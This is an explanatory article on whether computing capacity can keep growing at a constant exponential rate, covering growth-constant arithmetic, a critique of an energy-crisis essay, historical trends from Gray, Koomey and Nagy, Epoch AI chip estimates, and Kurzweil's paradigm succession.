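# Can computing capacity keep growing at a constant exponential rate?

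## What does it mean for computing capacity to grow at a constant rate?

Computing capacity is the number of operations per second that one machine, or all machines together, can perform. Since the first electronic computers, its growth has been closer to exponential than linear. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Prices, energy use and the total stock of machines have also changed roughly exponentially, though at different rates.

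Forecasts of computing and artificial intelligence (AI) often extend this history by assuming that capacity grows in proportion to what already exists, and that the proportion stays the same. Under this assumption, the growth rate doesn't change when one technology replaces another or when machines take over more of the work of designing their successors. The assumption can be written as one equation with one constant, and people often get that constant wrong.

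### The equation and its solution

The line is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ky$$

Here y is the quantity that grows, t is time in years, and k is the growth constant. The left side is the speed at which y increases. So each unit of existing capacity yields the same amount of new capacity every year, however many units there are. In *The Socio-technological Singularity*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen describes a stable mechanism "producing a fixed number of new items for a given number of existing ones".

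To solve the equation, divide both sides by y and integrate from time zero, when the quantity has the value y₀. That gives ln y − ln y₀ = kt, or

$$y = y_0 e^{kt}$$

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, this is a straight line with slope k. Setting y = 2y₀ gives the doubling time, ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k. "Constant exponential growth" means that this doubling time doesn't depend on y₀ or t, so the fortieth doubling takes as long as the first.

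A quantity with growth constant k grows by a factor of eᵏ each year. This is always more than 1 + k, because capacity added in January contributes to further growth by December. The yearly percentage is therefore higher than k, though the difference hardly matters when growth is slow. *What Next?*, a list of research goals that the computer scientist Jim Gray drew up in 1999, puts the growth of his field's scientific literature at about 15% a year, which means that k is 0.14 and the literature doubles every five years. The difference becomes large when growth is fast. With k = 2, the quantity grows by 639% a year, not 200%.

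| Growth | k (per year) | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 0.35 | 1.41 | 24 months | 32 |
| Doubling every year | 0.69 | 2 | 12 months | 1,024 |
| 2.5x a year | 0.92 | 2.5 | 9 months | about 9,500 |
| 3.3x a year | 1.19 | 3.3 | 7 months | about 153,000 |
| k = 2 | 2.00 | 7.39 | 4 months | about 485 million |

A constant k is a strong condition because k can depend on neither the date nor y. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) discusses growth proportional to a power of y. The doubling time stays constant only if that power is 1, which gives a pure exponential.

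A population of bacteria grows in proportion to its size because each bacterium divides. Computing capacity can contribute to its own growth in other ways, since engineers design new processors on existing ones and chip makers pay for the next factory out of sales from the last. Sandberg's overview includes a simple economic version of this feedback, in which an economy that reinvests everything it produces grows exponentially. But a quantity can also grow exponentially without feedback if something outside it, such as a research budget, grows by a fixed percentage a year. Both cases produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Without feedback, however, exponential growth ends when the outside input stops growing, no matter how much capacity has accumulated.

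### One equation, many quantities

The letter y can stand for several things, and a growth rate for "computing" has no meaning until someone picks one:

- transistors per chip, the subject of Moore's law;
- operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, or price-performance;
- operations per joule of energy;
- installed capacity, the total of all chips in use;
- stored information, in bytes.

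Even a single measure on this list can be calculated in different ways. For price-performance, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by the total price buyers paid for them. This weights each chip by its share of spending. Nvidia received most of that spending from 2023 to 2025, so the average mostly reflects its higher-priced hardware. Tracking only the chip with the best price-performance would give a different curve.

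These quantities have different growth constants, but simple arithmetic connects them. If y is the product of a and b, then ln y = ln a + ln b, and so

$$k_y = k_a + k_b$$

When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, and when one is divided by the other, the rates subtract. For example, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the largest AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year, or k = 0.47. Adding the two rates gives k = 0.94 for total performance, which is a doubling time of just under nine months.

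Over the same period, the power these machines need grew 2.0x a year (k = 0.69) and their hardware cost grew 1.9x (k = 0.64). Dividing performance by power and by cost shows that performance per watt grew about 1.28x a year (k ≈ 0.25) and performance per dollar about 1.35x (k ≈ 0.30). Roughly two thirds of the growth in performance therefore came from owners spending more, and one third from getting more for each dollar. This is again the distinction between feedback and outside input. Extrapolating performance at k = 0.94 mostly means forecasting that budgets will keep growing.

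The same subtraction can separate growth in useful work from growth in raw operations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that agentic inference capacity (roughly, how much work of AI agents the available chips can run) grew 4.6x in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6x. The ratio, about 1.8x, corresponds to an additional growth constant of 0.57, which is not included in a count of operations per second.

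### Capacity sold and capacity installed

Writers on AI hardware often confuse the number of chips sold in a quarter with the number in use. Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI converts each type into H100-equivalents before adding them up. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second. In Epoch AI's sales estimates, an A100, from the previous generation, counts for about 0.32 of a unit, and a B200, from the following one, for about 2.5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported cumulative sales of more than 15 million units.

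If the capacity sold per year, F, has grown at a constant rate k for a long time, adding up all past sales gives an installed capacity of S = F/k. Installed capacity therefore grows at the same rate as sales, and the ratio of yearly sales to installed capacity is k.

Gray remarked in *What Next?* that if capacity doubles every 18 months, the next 18 months will bring as much new processing as all the processors ever built. The same is true of every doubling period of any exponential. In *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, Makarenko (2011) fitted curves to the world's yearly production of digital data from 2006 to 2012 (the last figures were projections) and integrated to get a running total. On his preferred curve, yearly production stays at 45% of everything ever produced for about 90 years. Makarenko takes this ratio as a measure of how actively humanity uses its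 data, but it is the growth constant of the early part of his curve, 0.451. The ratio falls to 39% by the end of 2013 because the curve is an S-curve and its growth starts to slow.

When k changes, sales and installed capacity grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI capacity tripled in 2025, and that buyers added 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 was 1, buyers added 2 during 2025 and 2/2.7 = 0.74 during 2024, so the stock at the end of 2023 was 0.26. Installed capacity thus grew almost fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. If additions then grew 2.5x a year, the stock would grow 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027, gradually approaching 2.5x. A forecaster who estimates k from installed capacity will notice a slowdown late, because the stock's growth rate still partly reflects the earlier, faster years.

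Epoch AI's widely quoted headline figure is that "total available computing capacity" from AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Lower down on the same page, Epoch AI explains that its analysts fitted the trend to H100-equivalents sold per quarter, not to total capacity. In a newer estimate, published in October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions, which are the same kind of quantity, grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. A single exponential fitted to both periods averages the fast growth of 2023 with the slower growth since, and describes neither very well.

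Scrapped chips complicate the picture less than one might expect. If a fixed fraction d of the stock wears out each year, then S = F/(k + d), and the installed total is smaller but grows at the same k. Epoch AI ignores wear for this reason: capacity grows far faster than it decays. At 2.5x a year, everything installed more than three years ago makes up about 6% of the total. Owners could throw all of it away and buyers would replace the loss in under four weeks. (At two-year doubling the same old chips would be 35% of the total, and throwing them away would hurt.)

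### How an error in k compounds

Suppose two forecasters agree on today's capacity but disagree slightly about the growth constant k. Their forecasts differ by a factor of e^(Δk·t), where Δk is the difference between their values of k, so this factor grows exponentially. If one expects capacity to grow 2.5x a year and the other 3.3x, Δk is about 0.28. After one year, the higher forecast is only about a third larger than the lower one. After ten years, one forecaster expects growth by a factor of about 9,500 and the other by about 153,000, which is sixteen times as much.

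These estimates come from the same institute, for nearly the same quantity, over overlapping periods. The statistical error within a single estimate makes an even larger difference. The 90% confidence interval around 3.3x per year runs from 2.7x to 4.1x. Over ten years, that compounds to total growth of between about 20,600x and about 1.3 million x, so a range that looks narrow as a yearly rate spans a factor of 65 after a decade.

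A mistake about the starting level y₀ matters much less. It multiplies every later value by the same factor, so if k is right, it shifts the predicted date of every milestone by the same amount. Starting a factor of two too low, for example, makes every predicted date one doubling time late. This is fortunate, because nobody knows the level of some quantities well. *The Information Catastrophe* (2020) uses an IBM estimate that the world produces 2.5 billion gigabytes of digital data a day, or about 910 exabytes a year (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Makarenko's figure for 2010 is higher, at 1,143 exabytes, so the two must be counts of different things.

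### A worked example: running the Internet out of electricity

Lahoz-Beltra's short essay *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (2014) makes nearly every mistake that this equation permits, and it includes its computer code, so readers can check where each number comes from. The essay criticises the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects exponential progress in computing to lead by 2045 to a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms human life. Lahoz-Beltra, a mathematical biologist, objected that exponential growth presupposes unlimited energy. To show this, he used dy/dt = ky to model the information stored on the Internet, which he called the "noosphere", a word from the 1920s for the sphere of human thought.

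His inputs look reasonable. He starts from 1,000 exabytes in 2013 and assumes that the data in the world's data centres doubles every two years. The starting level is probably too low, as he acknowledges. One of his sources estimates that the United States alone held 898 exabytes, nearly a third of the global total, which implies about 2,700 exabytes worldwide. This error makes little difference because it amounts to 1.4 doublings, or less than three years of growth.

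Lahoz-Beltra mistakenly concludes from "doubling every 2 years" that k = 2, and his code contains that value. A two-year doubling time means k = ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35, while k = 2 means doubling about every four months. For comparison, Makarenko's exponential fit to real production figures has k = 0.40.

For 2030 the code therefore gives 5.8 × 10¹⁷ exabytes, which the essay rounds to "around" 10¹⁷. With the correct constant, the answer is 362,000 exabytes, so the mistake inflates the result by a factor of more than a trillion over 17 years. Lahoz-Beltra then says that 10¹⁷ is 21% of the number of atoms in the universe, which he takes to be 10⁷⁸. The correct fraction is 10⁻⁶¹. The 21% seems to come from dividing the exponents, 17 by 78.

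His figure for 2045 is 4.295 × 10¹² exabytes. This is *smaller* than his figure for 2030, by a factor of more than 20,000, in a model where information only ever grows. The number equals 1,000 × 2³², exactly what one gets from 32 years of yearly doubling, and the essay's introduction does mention human knowledge doubling every 12 months. So there are three growth constants at work, and they lead to very different worlds:

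| Growth constant | Where it appears in the essay | Exabytes in 2030 | Exabytes in 2045 | Year in which electricity use would reach 100% of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | the stated two-year doubling | 3.6 × 10⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁷ | 2024 |
| 0.69 | the figure for 2045 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 4.3 × 10¹² | 2018 |
| 2.00 | the code and the figure for 2030 | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 6.2 × 10³⁰ | 2014 |

The last column, which is not in the essay, shows what happens if electricity use grows at the same rate as stored information and the supply stays fixed. Lahoz-Beltra starts with the Internet using the output of 30 nuclear power stations, or 2% of the world's electricity. Reaching 100%, or 1,500 stations, means growing by a factor of 50. That takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings, or a little over 11 years at one doubling every two years.

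Yet Lahoz-Beltra dates the crisis to 2062, because in his figures electricity use grows linearly, by 30 stations a year, rather than exponentially. It rises from 30 stations in 2013 to 990 in 2045 and 1,500 in 2062. Between 2013 and 2045, stored information grows by a factor of 4.3 billion (on his own figure for 2045) and electricity use by a factor of 33. The energy needed per byte must then fall about 130-million-fold, even though his argument is supposed to hold "with current technology".

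With consistent units, then, his conclusion gets far more alarming. It also gets testable, and it fails the test: 2018 and 2024 have both gone by, and data centres have not swallowed the world's electricity. The reason is the subtraction rule from earlier. Electricity use is the amount of information divided by the amount that a given supply of electricity can sustain, so

$$k_{\text{electricity}} = k_{\text{information}} - k_{\text{efficiency}}$$

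If information and efficiency both double every two years, the right side is zero and the Internet's share stays at 2% while both trends last. If efficiency doubles only every three years, the share doubles every six years, and the 5.6 doublings take about 34 years. The recomputed dates in the table were all calculated with k_efficiency = 0, so efficiency gains make them later, as does growth in the world's electricity supply.

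An efficiency constant of that size is quite ordinary. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (k = 1.19). According to its *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (k = 0.83). The difference, 0.36, corresponds to efficiency doubling in a little under two years. This rough figure covers a short period and concerns AI chips, not the storage servers of 2013, but it indicates the size of the efficiency term that Lahoz-Beltra left out.

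He did write that civilisation could still reach the singularity after a change to far more efficient hardware, and he sketched a machine with DNA for memory. But he treated efficiency as something that would have to arrive in one leap, when it was already growing exponentially in ordinary silicon, with its own constant k. His underlying worry still holds, because any gap between the constants for capacity and efficiency compounds. In the largest AI data centres, the constant for capacity is currently 0.83 a year higher than the one for efficiency, and ten years of that gap would multiply the power demand of the record holder by about 4,000.

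## Has the growth rate been constant so far?

The growth rate has not been constant over the past century or so. Jim Gray's *What Next?* includes a chart of computing performance per dollar from 1890 onwards, in which Gray saw three growth curves. Before transistors, from 1890 to 1960, performance per dollar doubled every seven years (k = 0.10). With discrete electronics, from 1955 to 1985, it doubled every 2.3 years (k = 0.30). From 1985 until Gray's talk in 1999, as manufacturers packed more and more transistors onto each chip, it doubled every year (k = 0.69).

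A single exponential fitted to the whole chart would be misleading. Gray's rates add up to about 36 doublings in 109 years, an average of one every three years (k = 0.23), but performance per dollar didn't grow at that rate in any of the three periods. A forecaster who applied the century's average in 1999 would have expected roughly tenfold growth over the next decade, while one who applied the latest rate would have expected 1,024-fold growth.

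Judging by his own numbers, Gray seems to have overstated the last acceleration. His chart plots operations per second times bits per operation, divided by the price of the system, so only hardware should count. But later in the talk he attributes the yearly doubling to hardware improving by 60% a year and software improving by 40%. Hardware alone would give k = 0.47, or a doubling about every 18 months. After 1985, k would then have risen from 0.30 to 0.47, less than half the increase on the chart.

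### A century of records

Koh and Magee (2006) built their long series around three functions of machines, which are storing, moving and transforming information. This puts punch cards and optical disks on the same curve, and likewise mechanical calculators and supercomputers. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure, which assumes a constant k, and took the yearly rate from the slope. The economist William Nordhaus (2007) instead found "a major break in the trend around World War II" in his own measurements of processing speed.

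In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested statistically whether the growth rate was constant. They used six measures from Koh and Magee's data: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth and calculations per second, and the cost-based version of each. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only record values, meaning the best performance achieved by a given date. This suits patchy historical data because it requires information about only the best machine of 1935, for example, and not every machine built that year.

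To these records they fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter, λ:

$$y = \bigl(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\bigr)^{1/\lambda}$$

As λ approaches zero, this turns into the ordinary exponential, with β as its growth constant. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \beta\,y^{1-\lambda}$$

so the proportional growth rate is k = βy^(−λ). If λ is zero, k equals β at every level of y. If λ is positive, k falls as performance improves, and if λ is negative, k rises. Sandberg's growth proportional to a power of y is the same equation, and λ measures how far that power is from 1.

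The doubling time changes by λ ln 2 every year. If λ = −0.1, it gets about 25 days shorter each year, so a doubling time of two years shrinks to zero after 29 years. At that date y becomes infinite (a finite-time singularity). No real machine can reach that point, so growth must deviate from the curve earlier.

λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin for all six measures, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant growth rate for each. They also estimated singularity dates, but thought the errors were too large for the dates to be useful for predicting timing.

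Consecutive records often come from the same technology, so if one lies above the trend, the next probably does too. A simple regression ignores this and treats the records as independent, which makes the estimate of the slope seem more certain than it is. Nagy and colleagues' test let the errors correlate, less strongly for records further apart, and they could still reject λ = 0.

### Three curves that fit about equally well

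Three curves were candidates to replace the single exponential. The first was a hyperbola (the curve with negative λ), which has a singularity, a finite date at which y becomes infinite. The second, which Kurzweil had proposed, was a double exponential, in which k itself grows exponentially but y stays finite at every date. The third was two ordinary exponentials that meet at a break, with a higher k after it.

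A researcher who picks the date of a break in the growth rate by eye can support almost any conclusion. The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". So Nagy and colleagues let the fitting procedure choose the date.

They then compared the curves with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each free parameter. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five parameters, and the joined exponentials have six. Despite the extra parameter, the joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. But the differences were too small to rank the three curves.

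All three curves grow slowly early on and faster later, and they almost coincide over the historical data. They separate only afterwards. Gray's later doubling times, 2.3 years around 1970 and one year around 1992, give a rough illustration. If the doubling time keeps falling in a straight line, as on a hyperbola, it reaches zero in 2009. If k keeps growing exponentially, performance per dollar doubles about every six months by 2009. If k jumped once, in 1985, and then stayed constant, the doubling time in 2009 is still a year. Performance per dollar did not become infinite in 2009, so that hyperbola is ruled out. However, it rests on only two points, and a hyperbola with a later singularity would still be possible.

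In the joined exponentials model, k changed once, long ago, and has been constant since, which gives some support to the idea of steady growth. Nagy and colleagues were wary of this conclusion because a model that allows one change of trend does not rule out another, and they expected the model to predict poorly. They also declined to interpret the fitted breaks as technological revolutions, although Nordhaus had interpreted his own that way.

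Nagy and colleagues offered a possible reason for the hyperbola. They suppose that each record-breaking innovation has many requirements and arrives only when engineers meet the last of them. Its arrival date is then the latest of many random dates, and the latest of enough random dates usually follows one of three known probability distributions. They tie the cost of a technology to the probability that the innovation has arrived by a given date, so each distribution leads to a different growth curve. Growth is exponential or slower if the arrival dates have no upper limit, but faster than exponential if there is a latest possible date, in which case the singularity falls on that date. The explanation therefore assumes a latest possible date, which is what needs explaining, and nobody has shown that innovations have one.

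Koh and Magee published their database in 2006, so it can't show what has happened since. Record values are also poorly suited to detecting a slowdown. They can never fall, and when progress stalls, no new point appears, so a stall at the end of the series looks the same as the end of the data. The record for calculations per second is also set by the fastest machine built, so it can rise because of a bigger budget as well as better technology.

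### Slower growth since 2000

Energy efficiency shows the clearest fall in a growth constant. In 2010, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues found that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century (k = 0.44), a trend now called Koomey's law. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000 (k = 0.27). At that rate, efficiency grows 14-fold in a decade instead of 83-fold. During the slower period, chip makers lost Dennard scaling, the ability to make transistors smaller without raising their power density.

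The original straight line explained more than 98% of the variation in the data, but this is weaker evidence for a constant k than it sounds, because the data span so many doublings. After ten years at the slower rate, efficiency is about a sixth of what the old line predicts. On a chart that covers some ten orders of magnitude, that difference appears as a slight bend near the right-hand edge.

The slower rate is an average, and a company can beat it for a while. AMD reported that its mobile processors became 31.7 times more efficient between 2014 and 2020, or doubled in efficiency every 1.2 years. Leading AI supercomputers have stayed closer to the average. By the subtraction in the previous section, their performance per watt grew with k of about 0.25 from 2019 to 2025, almost the same as Koomey and Naffziger's later figure.

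### What a dollar buys

Whether growth in price-performance has slowed depends on which of Gray's figures is used for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (k = 0.40, a doubling time of 1.7 years). Its measure, operations per second times bits per operation divided by the price in constant dollars, is nearly the same as Gray's. k has fallen by about 40% from Gray's yearly doubling, but it may not have fallen from his 60% a year for hardware alone, which is within Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year.

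The comparison is loose, since Gray priced whole systems and Epoch AI prices only the chip or module. Even so, it is evidence against continued acceleration. If growth had followed a hyperbola or a double exponential, the doubling time should have become much shorter in the quarter-century after Gray's talk. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.7 years, while Gray's was between 1 and 1.5.

A comparison of two Nvidia chips sold nine years apart gives the same constant as Epoch AI's three-year fit. In 2025 dollars, the GB300, released in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold. Over nine years, that is k = 0.40. This agreement is about the best evidence for a steady rate in recent hardware.

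The growth rate looks constant only when averaged over whole generations of chips. Price-performance grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. During the slow period, most of the money went to the H100 and its close relatives, and buying the same chip again brought no gain except a lower price. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave about 25% more performance per dollar than one bought at the start of 2023. The average jumped when buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. A GB300 gave 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 bought at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the newer B300 made up the majority of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%.

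Because the series has so few steps, the estimated growth rate also depends on the method. Epoch AI's fitted line rises by 49% a year, but comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. Google's TPU v6e, which appears in the sales data from late 2024, already offered more than twice the performance per dollar that the average buyer got at the end of 2025. Part of that advantage is an artefact, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia.

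Measured growth also depends on the number format. If a chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, switching to 8 bits doubles the operation count but leaves Epoch AI's measure unchanged, because that measure multiplies the count by the number of bits. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman fixed the format at 16 bits and found growth of 36% a year (k = 0.31). He noted that new number formats and tensor cores (circuits that specialise in matrix arithmetic) had brought additional gains. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) fixes the format at 32 bits, with a warning that modern AI training typically uses faster, lower-precision calculations.

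The measured growth rate also depends on which chips are included. Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that Del Sozzo and colleagues looked only at Nvidia's data-centre processors and found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years (k = 0.48), compared with Rahman's 2.3 years for AI hardware in general. The Del Sozzo figure is secondhand, but a gap of this kind is plausible because a series that follows one company's top products should rise faster than one that also includes other companies' products.

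### The surge of 2023

Total AI capacity has grown at a less steady rate than price-performance. One exceptional year accounts for most of the difference between Epoch AI's earlier figure of 3.3x a year and its newer one of 2.5x.

The sales estimates behind the earlier figure show how exceptional it was. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 and 77,000 in the fourth, so growth had almost stopped. The combined total for Nvidia and Google then grew nearly sixfold in a year (k of about 1.8), from about 91,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, as ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s.

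The earlier figure is also based on uneven coverage. The data include AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from the first quarter of 2024, when they accounted for one-fourth of the capacity sold. Some of the rise at that point therefore reflects better coverage rather than more chips. Epoch AI thinks the effect on the growth rate is probably minimal, since these makers were probably smaller in earlier years. But if they had held the same share all along, the fitted rate would fall from 3.3x to roughly 2.9x a year.

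Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, still gives a growth rate of 2.5x a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't consider the evidence for this statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently started to ship its next chips, Rubin, but had not yet recorded any sales of them by the end of its July quarter. Quarterly figures can also vary a lot. For example, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

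The slowdown could mean that k has fallen, or only that 2023 was unusual. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019 (k = 0.83), close to the current rate. This would fit a fairly steady trend in AI capacity of 2.3x to 2.5x a year, with a temporary surge in 2023. But H100-era chips made up 77% of Nvidia's total in that estimate, so the 2.3x already includes the surge. Without it, the earlier growth would look slower, and today's 2.5x would look like an acceleration.

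### Why the choice of measure changes k

Operations per second measure how fast a chip can calculate, but many uses of AI are limited by other things, such as memory speed. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. It then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored context from memory. In this second stage, memory speed usually matters more than calculation speed.

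Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips serving an open model with a trillion parameters. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, memory is the bottleneck until about 870 people use the rack at once, and arithmetic is the bottleneck above that number. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the switch comes at 130 users. Which growth constant applies therefore depends on the workload.

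In May 2026, the estimated growth rate was 3.4x a year for operations per second (k = 1.22) and 4.1x for memory bandwidth (k = 1.41). In the long run, a system that needs both can grow only as fast as the slower-growing resource. The analysts modelled short and long requests, found little difference, and concluded that 3.4x a year described growth in the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size reasonably well.

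Six months later, however, Epoch AI reported growth of 4.6x for agentic inference capacity, far above the 2.6x for peak 8-bit operations. This is probably because it had changed its measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the new Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. In the test load, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds only about 1,000 new ones. The chips therefore have to fetch a lot of data but process little new prompt text.

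Blackwell chips do very well on agentic inference. One of them, the GB300, counts for eight times as much agentic inference capacity as an H200 (an upgraded H100 with more memory), although the GB300's lead in peak 8-bit operations is much smaller. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity but only half of its peak operations.

The 4.6x has an interval of 4.2x to 5.1x, which covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies shipped. It doesn't cover errors in the index, which may be the weaker part of the estimate. When Epoch AI's analysts checked the index against an actual model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half of the calculated throughput. An error of that size changes the estimated capacity, but it changes the estimated growth rate only if the index overrates new chips more than old ones. A test on the GB300 alone can't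 rule that out.

Epoch AI also does not expect the 4.6x growth rate to last. The chips that buyers added in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agentic capacity of those added a year earlier. This increase was smaller than the installed total's, so the total's growth rate will gradually fall. The next generation of chips should also bring a smaller gain, multiplying inference capacity per chip by about 2.2 from the GB300 to Rubin, compared with eight from the H200 to the GB300.

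The computation used to train the largest language models has grown even faster, at 5x a year since 2020 (k = 1.61), according to Epoch AI's dashboard. This measure counts the total operations in a training run, so it isn't a capacity. Developers have raised it by using better chips, using more chips at once, and training for longer. Quoting 5x a year as the growth of "computing power" combines all three effects.

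The constants below describe different quantities, so only rows with the same measure show whether k has changed.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | k (per year) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, whole systems | 1890–1960 | 7 years | 0.10 | *What Next?* |
| Performance per dollar, whole systems | 1955–1985 | 2.3 years | 0.30 | *What Next?* |
| Performance per dollar, whole systems | 1985–1999 | 1 year (hardware alone: 1.5 years) | 0.69 (0.47) | *What Next?* |
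| Six series of performance records | mostly from the nineteenth century to the early 2000s | shrinking | rising | Nagy and colleagues |
| Operations per joule | about 1950–2000 | 1.57 years | 0.44 | Koomey and colleagues |
| Operations per joule | after 2000 | 2.6 years | 0.27 | Koomey and Naffziger |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 0.40 | Epoch AI |
| Installed capacity, Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 10 months | 0.83 | Epoch AI |
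| AI chip capacity sold per quarter, single fit | 2022–2025 | 7 months | 1.19 | Epoch AI |
| AI chip capacity sold per quarter | 2023 | about 5 months | about 1.8 | Epoch AI |
| AI chip capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | 9 months | 0.92 | Epoch AI |
| Installed AI capacity, 8-bit operations | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 9 months | 0.96 | Epoch AI |
| Agentic inference capacity | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 5 months | 1.53 | Epoch AI |
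| Computation per training run, largest language models | since 2020 | 5 months | 1.61 | Epoch AI |

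## Does a new technology take over when the old one is exhausted?

Computing has changed its basic components several times since 1890, and performance per dollar kept rising through each change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues from this history that every way of making computers, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the method nears its limit. He says a new method then takes over, which "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential".

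Kurzweil expects k to rise, because he estimates that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade and he expects spending on computers to grow too. But succession also matters to anyone who expects k to stay constant, because if a new technology always takes over in time, the limits of silicon chips are no reason to expect k to fall.

### Five technologies in a century

Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which plots instructions per second per $1,000 at constant prices. The machines belong to five technologies:

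- electromechanical calculators, like those of the 1890 US census;
- relays, switches that an electromagnet opens and closes, which codebreakers used in the Second World War;
- vacuum tubes, which switch a current without moving parts, as in the computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952;
- separate transistors, in the machines behind the first space launches;
- integrated circuits, with many transistors on one piece of silicon.

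(His relay example, a "Robinson" with which Alan Turing broke Enigma, merges two machines. Turing's bombes attacked Enigma, while the Heath Robinson attacked a different German cipher.)

In at least one of these changes, from relays to vacuum tubes, the old technology was far from exhausted. ENIAC, which ran on some 18,000 tubes in 1945, came only a few years after the first relay computers. Its builders could still have improved relays, but they used tubes because a tube switches in about a microsecond and a relay takes about a millisecond. The early history therefore shows that engineers adopt a better component when they have one. It is weaker evidence of what happens when the old component stops improving and no better one is ready.

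The technologies also lasted for very different lengths of time. Relays came about fifty years after electromechanical machines, and tubes came only a few years after relays. Tubes and separate transistors lasted ten or fifteen years each. Integrated circuits have now been in computers for more than sixty years, and nothing has replaced them. By Kurzweil's figures, performance per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, or about 21 doublings in all. Even at one doubling every two years, integrated circuits would have added 30 more since then. Most of the growth therefore happened within one technology, and the time between paradigm shifts has not kept halving.

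Integrated circuits can reasonably be divided into several paradigms, since manufacturers have changed the transistor's design and materials many times. But this requires a definition of "paradigm" that doesn't depend on the growth curve. If any change that kept growth going counts as a new paradigm, then the claim that a new paradigm always arrives in time is true by definition.

### What successors have to deliver

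In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling M the technology has used up:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{M}\right)$$

Far below the ceiling, the growth constant is close to a. It falls to a/2 at half the ceiling and to a/10 at 90% of it.

Now suppose that each successor's ceiling is F times higher than the last one, and that successors arrive every T years. Capacity then grows by a factor of F in every interval of T years, so the average growth constant is

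$$k = \frac{\ln F}{T}$$

With F = 1,000 and T = 20, k is 0.35 and capacity doubles every two years. If the next successor comes ten years late, the same thousandfold gain takes 30 years, and capacity doubles only every three years during that time. Even if every later successor keeps to the 20-year schedule, capacity stays at about 1/32 of what it would have been without the delay.

The formula does not require F and T to stay fixed. If a successor offers only a hundredfold gain, the one after it has to arrive in 13 years instead of 20 for k to stay the same. Growth stays at a constant exponential rate only if changes in F and T keep offsetting each other. For growth to accelerate, as in Kurzweil's version, successors have to arrive ever faster or bring ever larger gains.

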